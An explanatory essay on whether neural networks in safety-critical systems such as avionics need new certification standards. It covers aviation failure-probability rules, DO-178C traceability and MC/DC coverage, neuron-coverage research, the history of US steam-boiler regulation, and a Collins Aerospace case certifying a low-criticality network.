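# Whether deep learning in safety-critical systems will need its own certification standards

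## What certification is, and what a learned component is

Certification is a finding by an authority or an accredited body that a product meets stated safety requirements. It usually happens before the product enters service, and sometimes again during use. It matters most for safety-critical systems, such as airliners, pacemakers, railway signals and industrial robots, whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. Certification methods were developed for parts that people design and that other engineers can read in a drawing or in source code. Engineers now want to put neural networks into the same systems, but a network's behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody writes it down. Many engineers and researchers argue that such parts will need new certification standards, and that a better understanding of deep learning, the technique behind modern neural networks, will make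 those standards possible.

### Certification and its relatives

A standard is a published document that sets out what a maker must do or show. It becomes binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract adopts it. In November 2026, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted revised standards for small airplanes, including standards for stall behaviour, structures and electrical systems (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*). Such acceptance makes an industry document a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator accepts for showing that a product satisfies a rule.

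Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations, which governs the systems of large airplanes, is law, while the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with it, is guidance. A manufacturer may propose another way to comply, and the FAA may ask for more evidence if it learns that following the circular would not produce a compliant design.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) provides the international definitions of certification and related terms. It defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils requirements set beforehand. An audit can feed into a certification, but it permits nothing by itself. A declaration is the maker's own statement that the product conforms. Certification is the same kind of statement from an independent third party, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate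 it issues. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifying or testing body is competent and impartial.

ISO/IEC count regulators as second parties, because they act for the users of a product, and the vocabulary has no word for a second party's statement. Under a literal reading, an FAA approval would not be certification. The word has never been used that way in aviation, and the wider usage, which covers authorities as well as accredited bodies, is the sensible one for safety-critical systems.

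Type approval is certification of a design. The authority examines the design once, and the manufacturer then has to show that each unit matches it. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) explains that in the United States, Part 21 of the aviation regulations governs aircraft type certification, and large transport airplanes must meet the airworthiness standards in Part 25. For cars, European authorities approve a vehicle type before sale, while American carmakers state for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal standards. Americans call this "self-certification", though the international term is "declaration".

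### From hazard to finding

Aviation has the most explicit version of the usual certification process. For a predictive windshear system, which warns pilots of a sudden change in the wind ahead, the manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. This lists the system's functions and what would happen to the airplane if each one were lost or went wrong. The software may be intricate, but the FAA circular reduces its possible failures to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of windshear prediction. Writing that list doesn't require reading the code, so this first step works equally well when the system contains a neural network.

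The manufacturer then grades each failure condition by its worst effects. The grade determines how often the condition is allowed to occur and how rigorous the development work must be. This level of rigour, called the assurance level, runs from A for catastrophic effects to E for no effect, according to the glossary of the aviation news service The Air Current.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
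|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
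| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The limit in the top row, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, applies to each failure condition, not to the whole airplane. Engineers estimate how many times the condition will occur over the life of all airplanes of the type, then divide by the total hours those airplanes will fly. If 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and a condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times. The rule's term for such a failure is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the whole life of the type.

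The number comes from some fairly rough arithmetic. By the FAA's account, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left systems a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard on an airplane to check the total was impractical, so the regulators later assumed that there were at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

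10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because service experience with them, together with the other safeguards, has been acceptable. It does not treat them as accident-rate goals. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and a figure below 10⁻⁹ carries little weight if experience shows that the failure can happen.

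The probabilities also suit only some kinds of problem. Engineers can estimate the rate at which a pump or a relay wears out, but a programming mistake is present from the start and causes harm whenever a particular input triggers it. The FAA therefore distinguishes an error, such as a mistake in requirements or design, from the failure that it may cause. Engineers could find the errors in a simple system by inspection and exhaustive testing. Exhaustive testing of a complex system is impossible or impractical, so manufacturers may instead use development assurance, which is planned work to show, to an adequate level of confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors.

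The assurance level governs how strict that work must be. Level A software therefore comes with a record that its developers did the most demanding set of tasks, not with a measured failure rate of one in a billion hours. The industry trusts the software because it believes those tasks catch the errors that matter. Much of the dispute about neural networks is over whether the same belief can hold for them.

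For airborne software, the tasks appear as objectives in DO-178, published by the US standards organisation RTCA. They include traceability (a documented link from each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it) and structural coverage (a measure of how much of the program's structure the tests have exercised). The evidence is the documentation the work produces, which in the FAA's outline of a typical safety analysis includes the system's functions and boundaries, a parts list with assurance levels, the failure conditions with their grades and probabilities, and an account that traces the work to its conclusions and supports the assumptions.

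The manufacturer submits all this, and the authority decides whether the requirements are met. The agency urges applicants to agree on the means of compliance early, which makes sense where no accepted method exists. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes how the agency works with individual companies on neural networks in avionics, using issue papers tailored to each project.

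Failures of the same severity do not always call for the same level. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for a system on a small uncrewed aircraft, even if the system's failure could lead to loss of control. The agency wants the industry to gain its first experience with learned components in such low-risk uses.

### How training makes a component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of instructions written by a person. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how much each intermediate result counts towards the next. A network is "deep" when several layers of these operations lie between input and output.

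*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes any deep learning system by four ingredients: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. For a camera system that spots other aircraft, engineers choose the architecture, written f(x; θ), where x is a picture and θ is the set of all the weights. They collect pictures, and people label each one as showing an airplane, a bird or a drone. Training on labelled examples is called supervised learning. The engineers express the task as a loss, L(θ), a number that grows as the network's answers get further from the labels.

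The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. A computer then repeats one step a great many times:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

The gradient, ∇L, gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. With η at 0.01, a weight of 0.80 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.80 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.78. When training ends, the engineers test the network on pictures that were not used in training. The network's performance on such inputs is called generalisation, and it is what the camera's user cares about.

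A trained network is only partly a black box. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. The difficulty, in their view, is complexity. An inspector can read every number in the network and still find no document that explains why one of them is 0.78, because no engineer chose that value. The FAA notes that a large network may contain thousands of weights and that nobody can trace their arithmetic to a higher-level requirement. Many current networks have millions or billions of weights. With some adaptation, conventional methods can still cover the hardware and hand-written code that carry out the arithmetic, but they can't cover the weights.

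The training data therefore serves part of the purpose that a design document serves in other systems. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. If the camera's training pictures contained no drones at dusk, reading the code will not reveal that.

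### Frozen models and models that go on learning

After training, engineers can freeze the network so that its architecture and weights no longer change. On suitable hardware, a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so the common complaint that neural networks are unpredictable because they are "non-deterministic" does not apply to it. Its output may still be surprising for an input that nobody has tested.

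A frozen model may perform worse than it did at approval because its surroundings change. For example, new kinds of drone appear and airports change their lighting. The FAA expects the developer to consider the whole range of conditions that the product will meet during its life, and handles later departures from that range through the same in-service safety programme that covers conventional equipment.

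The FAA calls frozen systems "learned AI" and systems that keep changing in service "learning AI". A system is still learned AI if its developer records flight data, trains the model further on the ground and installs an update. Each new version has to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often the system can be updated. Learning AI has no fixed version to examine, so assurance would have to cover the learning itself, including the chance that the system learns something false and gets worse. The FAA regards this as a research topic and thinks it may require new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification.

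The first industry standard for machine learning on aircraft avoids the problem, because its first version will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, according to The Air Current. A joint committee of the US-based SAE and the European organisation EUROCAE has worked on the subject since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their progress report on the standard, gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

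In Europe, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and in September 2026 the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses to public comments, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also published a draft of wider technical guidance that covers reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results and penalising bad ones. Despite the name, a system trained this way need not keep learning in use, because engineers can freeze it after training like any other learned system.

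EASA's numbered AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. They run from 0 to 3 and describe the human role, from background analysis of information at level 0 to operation with little or no real-time human involvement at level 3. A level 1 system that only advises a pilot could still need a strict assurance level if bad advice at the wrong moment could bring down the airplane.

### Two meanings of "certified"

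Machine-learning researchers use the word "certified" for something that involves no authority. In their papers a certified network is usually one with a mathematical proof about its outputs. The commonest kind concerns small disturbances. For a given picture x and a chosen bound ε, the proof establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where f now stands for the label that the network assigns. In words: no alteration of the picture up to size ε, by the chosen measure of size, can change the label. "Certified accuracy" is then the share of test pictures for which the label is right and the proof also goes through.

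This guarantee is real but narrow. It holds only for the pictures the researchers checked and the disturbances they chose, which may have little to do with fog or a dirty lens. The label can also be wrong, since a network can be proven to label a drone as a bird under every one of those disturbances. "Formal verification", the general term for proving that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, would be a less confusing name. A manufacturer could offer such a proof to a regulator as one piece of evidence, but the regulator would still have to decide whether the property was the right one and whether the airplane was safe with the network on board.

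## The argument for new standards, and three ways to read it

The case for new certification standards has five premises:

1. Learned components are taking on functions whose failure can kill people.
2. Existing standards assume designs that people can read.
3. Testing a network cannot make up for being unable to read it.
4. Certification therefore needs new practices.
5. A better understanding of deep learning will supply them.

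Someone can accept everything down to the need for new practices and still doubt the forecast at the end.

An expert committee of the US National Academies came closest to endorsing the whole list in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). It pointed to neural networks in driving, medical imaging, traffic control and avionics, and observed that safety standards require components that engineers can interpret and trace. Many of those standards do not directly address machine learning, and a few forbid some uses of it. The committee called for new standards and a new engineering discipline combining machine learning and systems engineering.

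The committee's best point about testing is that it is hard to say which situations a set of training pictures covers, because any camera picture differs greatly from every other when compared pixel by pixel. An inspector also cannot find the gaps by looking inside the network.

Its numerical comparison is weaker. The National Academies committee compares the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with the 99.9999999% it says safety-critical systems need, and concludes that machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. But the 97% is measured per picture, and aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ is a failure rate per hour of flight. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and at 97% accuracy the classifier would mislabel about 1,080 of them. How many of those mistakes endanger anyone depends on the rest of the system, which may compare successive pictures or check them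 against radar. The committee expects engineers to reach the required failure rate through such system design.

Aviation's standards bodies take a middle position in the argument. In April 2021 the joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE published a "statement of concerns", which SAE International issued as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. The committee compared current aerospace standards with the usual way of developing a learned component, and outlined what a new standard would need. EUROCAE described the document as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". The journalist Graham Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the conclusion that the industry would have to develop new means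 of compliance. According to the aviation news service AIN (2021), the document also proposed a staged plan for writing the standard. The committee then began drafting without waiting for a theory of how networks learn.

Simon and colleagues think that some regulation will probably be necessary but that a technology is hard to regulate if "we cannot clearly describe" it. They suggest that a theory identifying the important variables and mechanisms in large models could help with reliability, oversight and control. They offer this as one motive for their research and do not argue it at length. They also have in mind a theory that puts accurate predictions of average behaviour ahead of guarantees about the worst case, but the worst case matters most for a level A system.

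*How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an opinion article in Aviation Week, questions whether certifiers need to look inside an AI system at all. It draws a comparison with pilots, whom authorities certify through ground school and a check ride, not by studying their neurons. The article's equivalents for AI are representative training data and demanding simulator tests.

### What "better understood" could mean

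People who expect new standards often say the standards will come "as deep learning is better understood". The phrase has at least three readings, each with different implications for what regulators should do.

The enabling reading is that understanding why networks fail makes certification possible, because nobody can write a sensible requirement without it. Simon and colleagues mean something like this. If they are right, effective rules should come after the science, and rules written without that understanding should achieve little.

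On the duty reading, understanding makes certification obligatory, because people must take a precaution once they know about it. The classic legal example involves two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, which were towing coal barges north from Virginia in March 1928 when each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their masters' private radio sets were out of order. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could hardly be accused of falling below the trade's usual practice.

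Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, found the tugs liable anyway. A whole trade, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". It was enough for him that an adequate radio set was cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection. The ruling is narrower than the quoted sentence, since some tugs carried radios and Hand had no settled custom to overrule. Assigning blame after a loss also differs from certifying a product. Still, the case suggests that once makers can buy a cheap and reliable way of finding a network's faults, courts and regulators will expect them to use it, even if nobody can fully explain the network.

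On the stopgap reading, special standards exist because engineers do not yet understand trained networks well enough. SAE and EUROCAE are writing one for learned components because the ordinary standards do not work on them. If researchers could turn a trained network into something an engineer can read, the ordinary standards would apply again and the special one could lapse. Special rules should therefore be most demanding at the start and be relaxed as knowledge grows. A regulator who accepts this reading should act before researchers reach that point, whereas one who accepts the enabling reading has a reason to wait.

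### Steam boilers: accidents, science and rules

Steam boilers make a good test because they too spread before anyone understood their failures. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, drew the parallel with software in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", a 1992 paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She writes that engineers quickly learned how steam behaves in a cylinder but knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion weakens it. They fitted safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames both the lack of scientific understanding and poorly trained operators who could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

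The table lists events in the United States in chronological order. It draws mainly on *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) and *Engineering History*, by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

| Period | Accidents | Science and technique | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1824 | *Aetna* explodes in New York harbour; 13 die | Philadelphia mechanics found the Franklin Institute | A move in Congress against high-pressure boilers fails |
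| 1830–1836 | *Helen McGregor* explodes near Memphis; about 60 die | The Franklin Institute runs boiler experiments with federal money | A bill of 1832 fails |
| 1838 | *Moselle* explodes near Cincinnati; 151 die | | First steamboat safety law |
| 1849–1852 | More steamboat disasters | The Patent Office circulates the Institute's findings; better pumps and gauges spread | Second steamboat safety law |
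| 1905–1915 | A factory boiler explodes in Brockton, Massachusetts; 58 die | | Massachusetts boiler rules (1908); first ASME boiler code (1915) |

Accidents came first every time. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that legislators in 1824 had almost no information about engines or boilers and that their resolution failed, which fits the enabling reading. The Franklin Institute's team then spent five years on experiments, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen, and the belief that water injected into a hot boiler flashed into steam at very high pressure. Injecting water lowered the pressure. An engineer who believed otherwise had a reason not to refill a boiler when it was running low and most dangerous.

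Both steamboat laws came after these experiments, so they allow a rough comparison. Under the 1838 law, the U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, inspectors gave an opinion on whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use". The law gave them no criteria, and the boat's owner paid each of them five dollars per inspection. The law also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner showed otherwise, but few victims sued.

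In 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced the opinion with a measurement. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each high-pressure boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick, could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch and so had to withstand 165. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this one. In modern terms, the stress in the wall of a thin cylinder is

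σ = p × d / (2t)

where p is the pressure, d the diameter and t the thickness of the plate. For the standard boiler at its working limit, that gives 110 × 42 / (2 × 0.25) = 9,240 pounds per square inch. A boiler twice as wide, with the same plate, could carry only half the pressure. The inspectors' certificate recorded the dimensions, the material and the test pressure, as well as the reason for any departure from the rule.

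Langlois and colleagues tested both laws against data from the western rivers, where 207 of the 272 accidents listed in one U.S. Congress document happened. They found no measurable effect of the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions per mile travelled were about 65% lower than their model predicts without it, after allowing for the existing trend, the age of the boats and crowding. Their figures imply 42 explosions in the three years up to 1852 and 47 in the next eight years.

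The law explains only part of the improvement in safety. Travel on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, while explosions per mile fell by 90%, mostly through small improvements by boilermakers and crews. Langlois and colleagues estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, the rate in 1860 would have been 0.0037 explosions per million person-miles. The actual rate was 0.0022. They suspect that federal research improved safety more than federal regulation did. That may be true, but their model has no measure of research, so it can't show whether they are right.

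Public alarm is an unreliable measure of the trend. The reference article *Steamboat Act of 1852* puts the death toll from boiler explosions at more than 700 in the eight months before the second law. The rates in Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths on the western rivers for that entire year, so either most of the victims died elsewhere or the larger figure is too high.

### How the three readings fare

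The enabling reading is only partly right about boilers. The same experiments preceded a law that failed and a law that worked. One reason may be that few people had read the results in 1838. The Franklin Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, while the Patent Office printed 10,000 of its own in 1849. But the laws also differed. The second gave inspectors a test they could carry out without knowing why boilers exploded. The test required some knowledge, such as how strength varies with diameter, but much less than a full theory.

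Leveson's evidence gives the enabling reading more support. The lead plugs failed because their designers misunderstood the danger, and she found a modern equivalent in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where spare parts protect against random breakdowns. It works for software only if the teams make different mistakes, and experiments cast doubt on that. Yet agencies had certified systems partly because they used the technique. Leveson warned that a standard which prescribes an unproven method may have no effect or may even increase the risk. There was also a case under the 1852 act. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a controversial safety guard that the Treasury Department introduced under the act as a failure of "scientific technology".

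The duty reading best explains the content of the 1852 law. On earlier boats, the water pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped whenever the boat did, so boilers ran low at the dock, where most explosions happened. A separately powered pump solved the problem, and many boats had one by 1852. Glass water gauges had become practical around 1850. Congress then required an ample water supply "whether such vessel is in motion or not", along with water and steam gauges. The law made all owners take precautions that careful owners were already taking.

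The stopgap reading is the weakest, because boiler rules multiplied as knowledge grew and incorporated that knowledge rather than being replaced by it. The 1852 law did not cover factory boilers, and more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. When the Brockton boiler exploded in 1905, no American state had a legal code for boilers, although scientists had understood steam generation for decades. Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain around that time and 383 in the United States. The United States had only about twice as many people, but Britain had been enforcing its safety standards since the late nineteenth century. After 1915 most American states wrote the ASME code into law.

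One detail does fit the stopgap reading. Congress dropped the presumption of negligence in 1852, in the same law that gave inspectors real criteria. Boat owners had lobbied for the change, so it isn't clear that better knowledge was the reason.

### Where the steam analogy fails

In Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, Boris Hanin, a mathematician who studies neural networks, compared them to steam engines. He said engineers first built great trains, then needed theory to get to rocket ships. The article concluded that researchers must prove that networks can multiply long before anyone can certify them to drive.

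The history of boilers does not support that order. Thermodynamics explained the engine, but the danger came from exploding boilers, and knowledge of iron plate and water levels saved passengers. Similarly, a theory of why training works so well might do little to explain why a particular network misses a pedestrian. The proofs about multiplication concern how many artificial neurons a network needs for a task, not whether a given trained network will behave safely on the road.

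Networks are easier to study than boilers in one respect. Experiments on them are easy to repeat, as Simon and colleagues note, and don't require explosions.

The more serious difference is in testing. The load on a boiler is a single number, and a boiler that holds at 165 pounds will hold at 110, at least until it corrodes or overheats. Inspectors could therefore test one hard case and trust the easier ones. There is no comparable measure of how hard a street scene is for a network, and success on a difficult picture does not guarantee success on an easy one. The National Academies give the example of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, which recognised a school bus in a picture but labelled it an ostrich after the picture was changed too slightly for a person to see.

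## Traceability and test coverage: where existing software standards stop fitting

The case for new standards assumes that the existing ones depend on designs people can read. We can check this for airborne software, because DO-178C lists the assurance levels at which each of its objectives applies. The assumption holds at levels A to C but mostly fails at level D, and Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, has relied on this to agree with the FAA on how to certify a small neural network.

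### What the links between requirements, code and tests show

Ground spoilers are panels on the wing that rise after touchdown and destroy lift, so that the airplane's weight settles on its wheels. Developers following DO-178C would first write high-level requirements for the spoiler software, such as raising the panels only when the pilot has armed them and the airplane is on the ground. They would then write low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write source code directly from them. A compiler turns the source code into the object code that runs on the airplane. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, not from the code.

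*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) points out that developers must keep two-way links between the requirements at every level, the source code and the test data. Each link supports a different conclusion.

| Link | What it shows |
|---|---|
| From requirement to code | The programmers built everything the requirements call for |
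| From code to requirement | Somebody asked for everything the programmers built |
| From requirement to test | Every requirement has tests, for normal and abnormal inputs |
| From test to code structure | Those tests ran the code as thoroughly as its level demands |

The last link fills a gap in the others. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that tests written from requirements may never exercise a function that no requirement calls for. It also gives an example of two programs that both meet a requirement to report when a stop light is red. One program checks whether the red lamp is lit, and the other checks that neither green nor yellow is lit. They give the same answer until the bulbs fail, when the second program reports a red light that isn't there.

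Structural coverage helps engineers find such surprises. They run the requirements-based tests and see which parts of the code never ran. Then they read those parts and decide whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

### Four tests for one decision

Hayhurst and colleagues wrote about the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, but DO-178C uses the same three measures of structural coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires evidence that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

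Suppose the spoiler program contains the decision "A and (B or C)", where A means that the pilot has armed the spoilers, B that the left wheels are on the ground and C that the right wheels are. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Spoilers | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | rise | Starting point for comparison |
| 2 | false | true | false | stay down | Compared with test 1, only A has changed, so arming matters |
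| 3 | true | false | false | stay down | Compared with test 1, only B has changed, so the left wheels matter |
| 4 | true | false | true | rise | Compared with test 3, only C has changed, so the right wheels matter |

Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but the number doubles with each added condition, while the minimum for MC/DC rises by one. A decision with 36 independent conditions has about 69 billion combinations, which would take a computer 22 years to test at a hundred per second. The minimum for MC/DC is 37 tests. Such decisions are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of 20,256 logical expressions in five level A avionics units, in which 81% of the expressions had a single condition and two expressions had 36 or more.

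MC/DC measures how thoroughly the tests exercise a program's logic, but full coverage does not prove that the program is right. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", all four tests still give the expected results and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The faulty program would raise the spoilers whenever the right wheels touched the ground, armed or not. Engineers could expose the mistake, still with four tests, by replacing test 2 with one in which only C is true.

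### Why one picture can cover a whole network

A neural network has very little logic of this kind. The program that runs the aircraft-spotting camera repeatedly multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes on the sums. Processing a single picture executes practically every line of the code.

Even the decisions are easy to cover. Many networks use a rule that a programmer might write as "if the total is below zero, replace it with zero". One picture produces thousands of totals, some negative and some positive, so it exercises both outcomes. The decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires no further tests. An engineer could replace all the trained weights with random numbers, making the network useless, and get almost the same coverage figure.

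Traceability fails too, because nobody can link individual weights to requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that treating the weights as data does not solve this problem. DO-178C allows developers to keep certain settings, such as configuration tables, in a separate data file, and a network's weights resemble a very long table. But developers must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is feasible for a short list of settings but not for a large network.

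The industry recognised the difficulty early. In *AFE 87* (2020), an Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) project, specialists from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organisations noted that existing assurance processes require explicitly specified behaviour and traceability down to the design, such as source code. They found a large literature on machine learning but little research on assuring its safety.

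*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, recounts the 2021 statement of concerns from SAE and EUROCAE. The committee worried that gaps in the training data could cause unintended behaviour that conventional tests would have trouble finding. It was also concerned that engineers would have to allow for uncertainty in conventional systems that receive a network's output, because they usually describe the network's performance in probabilities. Better traceability would not remove the need to allow for this uncertainty.

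### Counting neurons instead of lines

If running every line is too easy, testers could try to activate every neuron. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed this measure and called it neuron coverage. A neuron here is one of the network's small units of arithmetic, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold, t, for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed t at least once / all neurons

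DeepXplore compared code coverage with neuron coverage on ten randomly chosen inputs for each of several networks. Code coverage did not show which tests were more thorough, whereas neuron coverage varied with the network and the inputs. The paper also introduced a test generator that took several networks trained for the same task and searched for inputs on which they disagreed. The generator favoured inputs that activated neurons earlier tests had left inactive, which made the tests more varied.

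Neuron coverage is a real improvement on line coverage. But for one task, detecting malicious PDF files, the complete test set already reached 100% neuron coverage. A tester who relied on the measure would have had no reason to test further, even if faults remained.

Later experiments undermined the idea that covering more neurons finds more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributed the earlier successes mainly to the search for inputs that fool a network, a search that finds faults whatever the coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests designed to increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs, and tests biased towards some of the network's possible answers. A replication study, *Revisiting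 Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), again found coverage-driven methods less effective than methods that use the network's gradients to search directly for wrong answers.

These results do not settle whether neuron coverage could serve as an audit. Aviation engineers use coverage to judge tests that they have already written from the requirements. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against writing tests to make code run, because such tests can miss a requirement that the programmer forgot. Generating inputs to activate neurons, the approach that failed, is closer to that practice than to an audit.

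*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage scores of subsets of existing test inputs with the faults each subset revealed. The coverage measures included neuron coverage, several refinements of it and two based on "surprise", which reflects how far a network's response to a test differs from its responses to the training data. None of them was a good indicator of fault detection.

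Researchers have continued to propose alternatives. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists measures based on single neurons, whole layers and paths through the network. NeuraL Coverage, one of the better-known recent measures, treats each layer as a whole, but a critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), questions some of its assumptions. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates neuron coverage on large language models.

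Even a measure that did track faults would be hard to act on. An engineer can read a line of spoiler code that tests missed and work out what it is for, but usually can't do the same for a neuron that tests left inactive. The neuron might respond to drones at dusk, or it might do nothing useful.

### The cruise-level adviser

These problems don't arise at level D, where DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, source code or structural coverage. Developers have to write high-level requirements, test the finished program against them and keep good records. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a frozen network could satisfy every objective that applies at that level. Their method is to train the network first and then give it to the software developers as if it were a set of low-level requirements, which level D does not check. The standards for whole aircraft systems also cause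 little trouble, because their objectives treat each component as a black box. Planning, version control and quality assurance cause little trouble at any level, because they work much the same way for any technology.

Collins Aerospace took a compact neural network through the actual certification process. The network is used in the company's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot, and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a level D function, whose advice the pilot can always ignore.

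Collins gave the FAA a white paper that covered:

- the network's architecture, its intended use and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which it should work;
- the training data, how the company collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings;
- test results comparing the trained network with its requirements.

The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an FAA issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for particular kinds of equipment. Although the network was only part of a larger program, the FAA did not lower the required rigour.

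Kyle Ford of Collins said at a business aviation convention in 2025 that he saw no need to "reinvent assurance", according to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025). He argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology they use to build it. He also said that the function offered no new capability and that the aim was to test the route to certification, which took more than a year of work with the FAA. Neither he nor Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the adviser has entered service. They describe an accepted way to show compliance, which comes before approval of a product.

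The case refutes the claim that existing standards exclude all neural networks. It is weaker evidence against the need for new practices, because the FAA and Collins had to work out what evidence about training data and operating conditions would be enough. It is also of little use for judging systems whose failure can kill people, because a level D failure on an airliner has only minor effects, so regulators can accept a component without knowing what else it might do.

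### Why a camera is harder

Darren Cofer, the Collins engineer who co-wrote the paper with Bezzecchi, distinguishes two reasons why a network may be easy to certify. His *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) charts applications by complexity and criticality, and choosing a flight level is low on both. Low criticality lets developers treat the network as a black box. Low complexity gives them a chance to show that it has no unintended behaviour, which Cofer thinks could support approval even at level A, though this would require much more evidence than the cruise-level adviser needed.

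He calls a network low-complexity if it has a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. If a network has four such inputs and each range is divided into 100 steps, there are 100 million combinations, which a computer can check in about 28 hours at a thousand a second. Engineers would still have to deal with values between the steps, for example by proving a limit on how fast the output can change. If the network replaces a conventional algorithm, they can also use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for each combination. Researchers who want to prove properties of networks are drawn to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, for the same reason.

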